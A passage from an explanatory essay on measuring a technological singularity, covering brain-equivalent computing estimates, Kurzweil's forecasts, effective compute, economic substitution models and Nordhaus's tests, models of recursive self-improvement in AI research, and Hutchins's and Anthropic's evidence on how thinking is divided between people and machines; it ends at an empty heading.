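The range is so wide because the estimate is the product of three uncertain numbers. Better measurements could reduce the uncertainty in the number of synapses and the rate of signals. But the FLOP per signal depends on which details of a nerve cell matter to thinking, and settling this would require a much better theory of the brain or a working simulation. The estimate also depends on the task used to measure it. A person may need several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, which puts the brain far below one operation per second at mental arithmetic.

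Colossus 1, the data centre that held the record before Colossus 2's owner began building at a larger scale, had 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. At 16 bits, the whole data centre could therefore do

200,000 × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

Dividing computing power by the estimate for one brain gives the number of brain equivalents. The table also shows when two recent trends would reach a threshold if they continued. The first is the computing power that $1,000 buys, which grows 49 percent a year. The second is the world's total installed computing power, which triples every year from 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its threshold is the combined computing power of 8.2 billion people's brains.

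| FLOP per second in one brain | Brain equivalents in Colossus 1 | $1,000 buys one brain | Installed computing equals all brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 20 million | before 2023 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | 200,000 | 2032 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2,000 | 2043 | 2035 |

With the same machines and the same trends, the date on which $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain ranges from before 2023 to 2043. The date for all brains combined ranges over only eight years, because faster growth offsets an error in the brain estimate sooner. A hundredfold error takes 11.5 years to offset at 49 percent annual growth, about four years at threefold growth and less than three at fivefold. These dates are more precise than the data justify, since installed computing is unlikely to triple every year until 2035.

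Colossus 1 had the raw computing power of at least 2,000 brains, even at 10¹⁷ per brain. On any of these estimates, a single machine matched one brain years ago, and no singularity followed. Defenders of the definition therefore have to choose a higher threshold, such as all human brains together, or one based on price, such as the computing power of one brain for $1,000.

Comparing training computation with a brain also requires choosing a length of time. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years does about 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Even if a brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the training took about as much computation as five people's brains do in their first 30 years. By this comparison too, machines have passed the human level, but people need much less text to learn.

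### Kurzweil's forecasts

In 2005, Kurzweil expected that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as one human brain, which he estimated at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He assumed that the doubling time, already down to a year, would keep getting shorter.

In early 2023, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per second at 16 bits, roughly a 300th of what Kurzweil predicted. By the end of 2025, it bought about 9 × 10¹³, still less than a hundredth of his prediction. If this figure keeps growing by 49 percent a year, it will reach his prediction in late 2037, or between 2035 and 2041 at the ends of Epoch AI's range of growth rates. Counting 8-bit operations instead would bring the date forward by less than two years, and adjusting for the higher value of a dollar in 2005 would bring it forward by about one more. At the same 49 percent rate, $1,000 would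 buy the computing power of all human brains in about 2095, rather than in 2049 as Kurzweil predicted.

His forecast failed because the doubling time did not shrink. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 200 times as powerful as its 2016 P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. A dollar buys about 37 times as much computing power, whereas doubling every year for nine years would have given a factor of 512. An earlier Epoch AI study of graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 found an even slower pace, with a doubling about every two and a half years.

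These comparisons favour Kurzweil because they use specialized AI chips. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) instead plots 32-bit performance, which is lower because chips do fewer operations per second on longer numbers. Kurzweil does not specify the length of the numbers in his "calculations per second", and this choice alone can move a date by several years. Neither series includes the costs of electricity, cooling or buildings.

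In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept 2045 as the date of the singularity but used a lower estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and argued that $1,000 already bought about that much. Epoch AI's average reached roughly this level at the end of 2025, so his claim was at most a few years early. But lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 100 equals 11.5 years of progress at the current rate, which is most of the delay in his original forecast. Kurzweil had some basis for the lower figure, which Moravec had proposed long before. Still, a forecast is hard to test if both the available computing power and the level it must reach can change.

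Kurzweil was right that computing would keep improving exponentially for decades, but his forecast of cheap hardware was a poor indicator of what machines could do. By 2026, AI systems could write software and prove new mathematical results, even though $1,000 still bought only about a hundredth of the computing power he thought a human brain needed.

### More capability from less training

Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, yet GPT-5 did much better on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. They had to estimate because OpenAI had not published the totals. Training a language model usually begins with predicting text. OpenAI seems to have gained more by spending additional computation on a later stage, in which the model practises solving problems, than by building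 another very large model. The researchers expected the fall in training computation to be a temporary exception, because companies would soon increase the computation used in the later stage.

To compare models more generally, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its original form, the expected score p of a model on a benchmark is

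p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(M − D)))

where M is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If M equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. Fitting all the scores together makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of its uncertainty, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* explains.

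The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate was 6 points a year for models without this ability. Training computation grew about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase accompanied a gain of roughly 9 points among the ordinary models and 20 points once reasoning models arrived. The second figure is rough because little is known about the training of recent models, but the same increase in computation clearly does not always bring the same gain in capability.

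Part of the difference is the computation used to run models, which the training series leaves out. Reasoning models use more of it for each answer, so total computing may have mattered even where training computation did not. FLOP per second is also an incomplete measure, because running a model requires moving data between memory and chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

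The index has its own problems. A steady rise in points is exponential growth in the odds p/(1 − p), as with chess ratings, so whether capability is accelerating depends partly on the scale. A single score also hides differences between subjects. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. The index also does not measure how much of anyone's thinking has moved to a machine.

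### Counting better software as computing

One way to defend the computing-power definition is to count software improvements as additional computing. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, each operation is worth two of the old ones. Researchers call the total effective compute:

effective compute = physical FLOP × software efficiency

where efficiency is 1 in some base year. This deals with the imagined world where chips stop improving but algorithms do not, since effective compute would keep growing there.

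The size of the software gains is very uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Multiplied by the growth in training computation, it means effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, or about 7-fold using the low ends of both ranges and 32-fold using the high ends. After five years, the high and low figures would differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

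Prices also suggest rapid progress, but they are harder to interpret. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Better chips account for about 1.5-fold of this, which leaves a factor of 3 to 7 for better software, smaller models, competition between sellers and everything else. Epoch AI's summary gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The price can fall very fast once a small, cheap model can do something that previously only the largest models could, even if no single software improvement was nearly as large as the fall in price.

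A larger problem is that software efficiency depends on the task and scale at which it is measured. A new algorithm might need half as many operations as the old one for a small model, but a tenth as many for a large one. If the old algorithm could not do the task at any size, the efficiency gain is infinite. Researchers therefore have to choose a task, a scale and a base year before they can calculate effective compute, and others could reasonably choose differently.

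Effective compute also can't be converted into brain equivalents. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is an estimate of physical operations, so the conversion would require knowing how efficient the brain's "software" is relative to, say, a language model from 2020, which nobody knows. A defender of the computing-power definition can choose a threshold in effective FLOP without mentioning brains, but then needs another reason for choosing it.

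Effective compute therefore replaces the computing-power definition more than it rescues it. The original definition rested on the claim that enough computing would bring about the other changes, which could turn out to be false. GPT-5 was a small piece of evidence against a simple version of that claim, because it did better than GPT-4.5 with less training computation. GPT-5 used more effective compute than GPT-4.5, but the only reason for saying so is that it did better. When the amount of computing is inferred from capability in this way, it cannot explain or predict that capability.

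## Economic data and the limits of substitution

Economic output avoids the circularity of effective compute because statisticians measure it from sales, wages and prices, without needing to know about the chips or models behind them. Economists therefore tend to define a singularity by what happens to growth. The economics writer Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, uses the word for a period of growth so fast that the intuitions of standard economics start to fail. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth in world output "explosive" above 30 percent a year. At that rate, output doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent.

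This definition favours neither of the other two, so it helps compare them. If computing power grew a hundredfold, or people handed half their thinking to machines, we could ask in either case whether output had changed.

Davidson points out that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, although growth in world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened when families grew richer and began to have fewer children. Machines that could do people's work might restore it, because people can build machines much faster than they can raise children.

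### What a hundred times more computing is worth

Whether extra computing raises output much depends on how well it can replace human work. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives output from the things used to make it:

Y = [0.5 K^r + 0.5 L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is computing, L is human work, and r determines how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). When the price of computing falls 1 percent relative to wages, firms use about 2 percent more computing per hour of work if the elasticity is 2, but only about half a percent more if it is 0.5.

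Suppose L stays at 1 while K rises from 1 to 100. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and

Y = (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)² = 5.5² ≈ 30

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and

Y = 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5) = 1/0.505 ≈ 1.98

Output started at 1 in both cases. In the second case, it can never pass 2, however much computing people add, because the term 0.5/100 is already close to zero and the other term, 0.5, comes from human work.

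| Computing (K) | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 1.25 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 17 | 30 |
| 10,000 | just under 2 | 100 | 650 | 2,550 |

A translation agency may be close to the right-hand column, since a machine can write the draft that a translator would have written. A hospital that buys better scheduling software but employs the same number of nurses is closer to the left-hand column. More computing is enough to transform output only where machines can replace human work, because the work that still needs people otherwise limits output.

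That limit may be a long way off. With an elasticity of 0.8, output could still grow 16-fold before reaching its ceiling, and with 0.9 it could grow 512-fold. A very large change is therefore possible even if people remain necessary for something.

The same formula separates the two definitions of the singularity. Suppose K stays at 100 and better software raises the elasticity from 0.5 to 2. Output rises from 1.98 to 30 without any extra computing, because machines can now do work that only people could do before. The exact size of the jump means little, since it depends on where the two curves are set equal. But on this account, how much the computing adds to output depends on how work is divided between people and machines.

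*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what would happen if machines could do essentially all work. If machines did all production, including building more machines, growth would rise dramatically and labour's share of income would fall. This would break long-standing regularities in leading economies, such as steady growth. The paper treats the automation of research separately, because machines that do research can improve themselves as well as multiply.

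### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) turned this reasoning into a set of tests for signs in US data that growth in information technology was about to spread through the whole economy. He noted that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, which raised the question of why the rest of the economy had not sped up too.

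In his model, as the economist Robin Hanson summarizes it in *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. To see why in a simplified version, take the production function above, where computing earns half of all income at the start. If K grows 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25, computing's share reaches 87 percent after a century. Output grows at computing's share times 10 percent, so its growth rate rises from 5 to 8.7 percent a year.

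In Nordhaus's own model, people also invest part of their rising income in more capital. If they save a constant share, the growth rate itself eventually rises by about 10 percent a year, which is double exponential growth, the kind Kurzweil describes.

A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarizes six of the tests and what Nordhaus found.

| Expected as a singularity approaches | Nordhaus's finding for the United States |
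|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100 percent | Rising about 0.5 percent a year, so roughly a century away |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Costs were falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital grows large relative to output | It was slowly shrinking relative to output |
| Information technology makes up most capital | Its share was rising, but was more than a century from dominating |
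| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

The wage test relies on wages rising even as machines replace workers. In the example with an elasticity of 2, labour's share of income falls from 50 to 9 percent as K rises to 100. But total income grows to about 30, so wages rise more than fivefold, from 0.5 to about 2.75. This happens only while human work still adds something that machines don't. If people and machines were perfect substitutes, wages would not rise at all, and the test would miss the most complete replacement of people.

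Nordhaus tentatively concluded that the singularity was not near, and offered the tests as an early warning. One participant in the forum discussion objected that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technological change. A more serious weakness is that the century-long estimates assume the past rate of change will continue. Nordhaus measured how well computers replaced people at a time when computers could calculate and search but could not write a usable program or report. If software later became a much better substitute for people, the old data could not have shown it in advance.

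### After Nordhaus's data ended

US productivity growth has since risen. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it at about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade (Ma 2026, in *Fortune*). If this continues, the data will begin to meet one of the Nordhaus tests they had failed.

Productivity growth of 2.7 percent a year is weak evidence of a singularity. At that rate, output per hour takes 26 years to double. Productivity figures also vary from year to year, and US productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, during an earlier boom in computers and the Internet, but the faster growth did not last.

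Information and communication companies provide more specific evidence. In Ma's article, Stephen Brown of Capital Economics argued that these companies probably first cut staff because they had hired too many people during the pandemic. But they kept cutting while business boomed, which he took as a sign that AI was contributing a lot to productivity. His inference is reasonable for one industry, though strong demand and investment could also raise output per worker for a while.

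Investment has changed more clearly than productivity. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. This spending should raise information technology's share of total capital much faster than Nordhaus's old trend. But total capital changes slowly. If a country's capital is worth three times its yearly output, even investment equal to 2.5 percent of output adds less than 1 percent to that capital, before depreciation.

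Wachter and Wachter use this spending to infer what the companies expect. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion to the spending, so it makes sense only if they think a large productivity boom is possible. Wachter and Wachter set the size of the boom in their model to match investment projected through 2027. The spending is better evidence of what executives believe than an interview would be, but it doesn't show that they are right, because companies have invested heavily in booms that never came.

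Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's approach with a collection of indicators. It adds interest rates, which would probably rise greatly during explosive growth. The researchers set rules for how strongly each indicator points to a takeoff and record the results over time, so that one unusual series doesn't determine the conclusion. The lab also warns that all the indicators could be consistent with AI-driven explosive growth without proving that it is coming.

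### Does AI research need more computers or more researchers?

Substitution matters most in AI research, because better AI can speed up the work of making better AI. Here the roles in the production function are reversed, since machines could supply far more of the thinking that researchers do while the computing power available for experiments stayed the same. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in thinking would less than double the research done, while an elasticity of 2 would give about a thirtyfold increase.

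*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) made a first attempt to estimate this elasticity for leading AI companies. Its baseline model suggests that computing and researchers' work are strong substitutes, so a shortage of computing would not necessarily stop research from accelerating. But the result may reverse if progress depends on experiments as large as the leading models, because each experiment then takes more computing as models grow, and extra researchers have to wait their turn. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well enough, the researchers can keep working. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research computing, and hoped to run randomized trials later.

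Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call those findings inconclusive and set out a broader model. Cunningham works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and most of the other authors are university economists, including Whitfill and Wu. The team asks whether AI could produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which capabilities grow ever faster without more human researchers or computing power. This is less demanding than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time.

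The model tracks algorithmic efficiency, the software part of effective compute. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find further improvements. Earlier discoveries may also make later ones harder or easier to find. Progress accelerates by itself if making algorithms 1 percent more efficient increases the pace of new improvements by more than 1 percent. In Moravec's kind of growth equation, this corresponds to an exponent above 1.

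To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues write it as a product of three numbers:

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research 1. From Epoch AI's capabilities index, they estimate that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must bring 1 percent more research effort, or about 15 percent for each full point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

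The observed gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 percent a point, compounded. At 15 percent a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

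Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers are only part of what research needs. If the real gain was twofold, the return was only about 4 percent a point. But the return may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the return was 19 percent a point over that stretch, which is above the threshold.

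The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms for the early stage of training become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold for the whole training process. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort grows as they assume, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the observed 9 percent. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

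The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which measurements matter than for deciding whether the acceleration has begun. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

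### How an acceleration could run out

A loop that is strong enough today may weaken once AI has made the easy improvements. Suppose two parts of training each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that part to zero, the total falls only from 100 units to 50. Efficiency doubles but cannot rise further until someone improves the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results take little computing to check, as when engineers speed up a program, and less with new model designs, which need large training runs to test.

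Better algorithms may also need more computing to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

In the formula C = T × min(A, T), C is capability, T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise C until A reaches 100 and C reaches 10,000. Further algorithmic progress then has no effect on C until someone builds more computers. There is evidence for a weaker version of this limit, because past algorithms appear to have helped large models more than small ones. However, researchers may have found such algorithms only because companies kept giving them larger computers, and they might look for different ones if compute stopped growing.

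Computing was already important to research before AI agents became useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to the final training of released models. Revenue from better AI can pay for more machines, which creates a second loop through the economy, but construction takes time, and local opposition stopped at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

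The acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might get much better at programming and mathematics, where it can check its own answers, without improving as fast at work that depends on judgement or on information nobody has recorded. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithms could then improve ever faster without a similar acceleration in economic output. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

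### What output data miss

Output responds only after companies change how they work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is less than half a percent a year. These answers are hard to reconcile with the view that AI was a major cause of the 2025 productivity gain, unless a few firms gained a great deal. Brynjolfsson describes a small group of users who had automated whole processes and finished in hours what used to take weeks. If other firms copy them, productivity will grow faster over the next few years than the executives expected.

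Many benefits never appear in measured output, because statisticians count mainly what people pay for. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a medical letter may value the help highly, but the help adds nothing to measured output. Cunningham and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots for a time. The answers suggest that the benefit to users is substantially larger than the chatbot companies' revenue.

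Output data also show little of what changes inside AI laboratories. The programmer Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. If a thousand researchers each spent $600 a day for a year, the total would be about $220 million, less than a thousandth of 1 percent of US output. Machines could therefore take over most of the thinking in AI research before anyone noticed a change in national statistics.

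The same statistics can also show growth before there is any benefit. A data centre adds to measured output during construction, except for the value of imported chips and other parts. A country could therefore record an AI boom even if the finished data centres later did little useful work.

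## Observation of people and machines at work

To find out who did the thinking behind a product, which output statistics don't show, researchers can watch people at work or use the records people and machines leave to count what each did. The distributed-cognition definition depends on this kind of evidence, because applying the definition means comparing who remembers, calculates, proposes, checks and decides at two times.

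The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins came to study navigation almost by accident. In November 1980 he was aboard a US Navy ship to learn what the operators of its steam engines knew. He spent most of a day on the bridge while the ship came in from the open Pacific to Seattle, and that day led to *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995). Hutchins, himself a navigator, went to sea on a series of ships to see how navy crews navigated, as he recalls in *Navigating US Navy Ships*.

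### A position fix at sea

The crew usually works out the ship's position every three minutes. Someone announces the moment over the intercom. Two crew members, one on each side of the ship, then sight three landmarks the team has already chosen. Each looks through an alidade, a device that lines up the landmark with a compass scale, and reads its bearing, or direction in degrees. They report the bearings over the intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter sets each bearing on a kind of protractor called a hoey and draws it as a line on the chart. The three lines form a small triangle, which shows where the ship is. Meanwhile, another crew member measures the water's depth.

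One bearing therefore starts as a direction in the world and becomes a number on a scale, a spoken number, a written number, an angle on the hoey and finally a line. An error can enter at any of these steps. If the recorder hears 137 degrees instead of 127 and the landmark is two nautical miles away, the plotter's line misses the ship by about 700 yards. Two lines that aren't parallel always cross somewhere, so with only two bearings the mistake would look like a valid position. With three, the lines form an unusually large triangle, and the plotter can see that something is wrong without knowing who made the mistake.

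The crew also finds the ship's speed with hardly any arithmetic. The navigator spans the distance between two successive positions with a pair of dividers, moves the dividers to the chart's scale of yards, and ignores the last two zeros. If the ship has gone 1,500 yards, its speed is 15 knots. This works because an hour contains twenty intervals of three minutes and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards:

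1,500 × 20 / 2,000 = 15

Whoever chose the three-minute interval did most of this calculation in advance. An observer who counted the navigator's multiplications would get zero.

### A cockpit's memory

Hutchins used the same method on an airliner in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*. He had made more than 100 flights as an observer, but his account follows a standard procedure from an airline's manual rather than one particular flight.

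An airliner has to slow down before landing, and its wings then need a different shape to keep it in the air. The crew changes the shape in stages by extending slats and flaps. Each stage has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight, so the crew needs a new set of speeds for every landing.

In the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 that Hutchins describes, an instrument shows the aircraft's current weight, for example 121,600 pounds. One pilot opens a booklet to the card for 122,000 pounds, which lists speeds from 227 knots with the wing in its normal shape to 128 knots for landing. That pilot reads the speeds aloud, and both pilots slide small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. Ten to fifteen minutes later, as the needle nears a marker, the pilot who is flying calls for the next flap setting and the other pilot moves the flap handle.

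By then, the pilots don't have to recall the number 227, only see that the needle is close to the marker. Hutchins argues that speed bugs, though usually called memory aids, don't improve anyone's memory. Without them, pilots could memorize the speeds and compare them with the scale. The markers replace that task with a judgment about distance, and the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds even if the pilots forget them.

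Hutchins also found that pilots used the airspeed dial for a calculation nobody had designed it to do. On the final approach, the pilot who isn't flying must speak up if the speed is more than five knots from the target. The orange marker for the target speed is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target. An engineer who had specified a similar dial for another airliner told Hutchins that the specification didn't include the width of the marker's base. A list of what each instrument was built to do would not have included this use.

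### Why the method gives no number

In Hutchins's method, an observer follows one piece of information from each medium to the next. At each step the observer notes what changes, who can see the result and who would notice a mistake. Doing this before and after a new machine arrives shows which steps have moved. In some older cockpits, for example, pilots find the speeds in a table and write them on a plastic card with a grease pencil, while pilots with a flight management computer can read them on a screen. The computer does part of the search, but the pilots may still set the markers and compare their dials.

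The cockpit stores its speeds on the card, on two dials and perhaps in the two pilots' memories. The value of each depends on how it works with the others. The card matters more than either pilot's memory because the speeds in all the other places come from it, and having two dials is useful partly because the pilots can compare them. Three of the five places are outside anyone's head, but calling the cockpit's memory 60 percent external would mean very little, because a count leaves out how the places work together.

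Fieldwork is slow, covers few workplaces and depends on what the observer notices, but written records can't fully replace it. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, an analysis of the same kind of navigation work, points out that the ship's records tie readings to roles but don't otherwise show who carried out which task. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins emphasizes that people engage with things through their bodies as well as their words, and a log doesn't record that engagement.

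### Handing work over or sharing it

AI companies have a different kind of record, because their systems store what people ask for and what they get. Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its model Claude. In the March report, Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations into five types, grouped as automation or augmentation. Automation covers directive use, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, in which the user gives an instruction and then asks for changes. Augmentation covers working on a task together, asking Claude to check something, and learning.

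Claude, rather than a person, classifies the conversations by answering a set of questions about anonymized transcripts, according to Anthropic's January report (2026). Claude also judges whether each conversation succeeded, so the index relies on the product it measures.

In September 2025, Anthropic classed about 50 percent of use on its website as automation, and 77 percent of business use through its programming interface, which lets other software call Claude. By February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly on the website and automation had fallen sharply in the programming interface. These figures don't show a steady rise in delegation, but the mix of tasks also changed. Coursework, for instance, fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations on the website, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

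People who had used Claude for at least six months handed over whole tasks less often than newer users and worked together with it more often. They may have learned that working together gets better results, or the early users may have been different kinds of people doing different work.

The index's June 2026 report also rates how much Claude decides by itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Anthropic (2026) found that sessions in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model carry out long tasks, scored 0.37 points higher on average than other conversations. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in the ordinary products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

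Among conversations that used the same class of model, Claude Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points, which is good evidence that the division of thinking depends on more than the model. Licklider and Engelbart would have expected this, since both thought that the arrangement of people and machines mattered as much as the machine. But people who already want to delegate may choose Claude Code. The scale is also rough, because nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

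The automation share has two other weaknesses. Someone who asks for an email, rejects three drafts and explains what is wrong with each has done a lot of judging, yet the index can class the exchange as automation. The index also counts every conversation equally. If nine people each spend ten minutes discussing a recipe with Claude, and a tenth tells it to build an app that would take a programmer a week, the automation share is only 10 percent, even though the automated conversation contains nearly all the work.

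### Lines of code

Programmers keep unusually complete records, so many companies report how much of their code AI writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the share at Anthropic, based on the company's own count. The same article puts Claude Code's share of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, at 4.5 percent. The two figures are compatible because the first covers only the company that builds the tool, while the second covers a large part of the programming world.

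Neither figure measures thinking. An engineer might spend a morning working out that a program fails because of one minus sign, while a machine writes 500 lines of routine tests. Measured in lines of code, the machine did almost all the work. Anthropic has found that reviewing code is now the slow part, which limits the total gain just as Licklider's thinking time limited his. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If writing code takes 40 percent of an engineer's time and becomes ten times as fast, the engineer works only about 1.6 times as fast overall (1 / (0.6 + 0.04)).

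*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compares output across the whole company. Between December 2025 and May 2026, commits per engineer rose 5.1-fold, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Contracts processed per legal employee rose 3.1-fold, deals closed per salesperson 1.7-fold and hires per recruiter 1.4-fold. The apparent size of the change therefore depends on which job is measured. Part of the difference between jobs may come from demand, since a fast-growing company closes more deals for reasons unrelated to AI.

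The study also followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who did not, and found that the adopters wrote much more code afterwards. But the engineers chose when to adopt the agents, and those with ambitious projects had more reason to do so. Randomized trials avoid this self-selection, although they usually cover shorter periods.

More code does not mean proportionally more progress. Thomas Kwa, writing in a personal capacity, analysed what an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output implies for the speed of its research. In the discussion of his post, one commenter imagined a company where half the work is coding and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, the company could finish only twice as many projects and would therefore write only twice as much code. A five- or eightfold rise must therefore mean that people have started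 using code differently. For example, they may test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, raises a related objection to asking what fraction of work AI does. The question doesn't account for how having AI changes which work a company takes on. For instance, one Anthropic sales representative used AI to build a customized dashboard in three to four hours. If nobody would have built it otherwise, AI's share of the company's work rose without AI taking over anything a person used to do.

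### Hours and attention

According to Wilmers and colleagues, by August 2026 the AI agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. In research teams the ratio was 19 to 1. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that each employee is counted as working 40 hours a week, while the agents' hours are the total running time of all agents and their helpers, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes.

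The ratio of agent hours to human hours shows that machines are running a great deal, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute. An agent hour and a human hour are different amounts of work. An agent might do in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or spend an hour on something a person would see at a glance. If an agent starts ten copies of itself and all ten spend an hour on the same approach, the total rises by ten hours for one idea.

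How employees spend their time is more informative. In interactive sessions, agents spend about 80 percent of the time waiting for their next instruction. Employees outside the technical departments would need more than half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many now do "meta-work", such as writing instructions for agents and building systems to keep track of them. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, according to BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. This is direct evidence of a new division of labour and shows that the machines still depend heavily on people for instructions.

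Anthropic's economists found that the most valuable uses of AI at 58 of its business customers almost always required new processes, roles or reporting lines, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. When engineers wrote code faster, the gains stalled unless code review, sales and strategic decisions kept up. One company tried to double its expert reviewers' output by automating approvals, and the reviewers resisted. The economists chose the firms for variety, so their findings can't show how common these problems are.

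### Who leads the research

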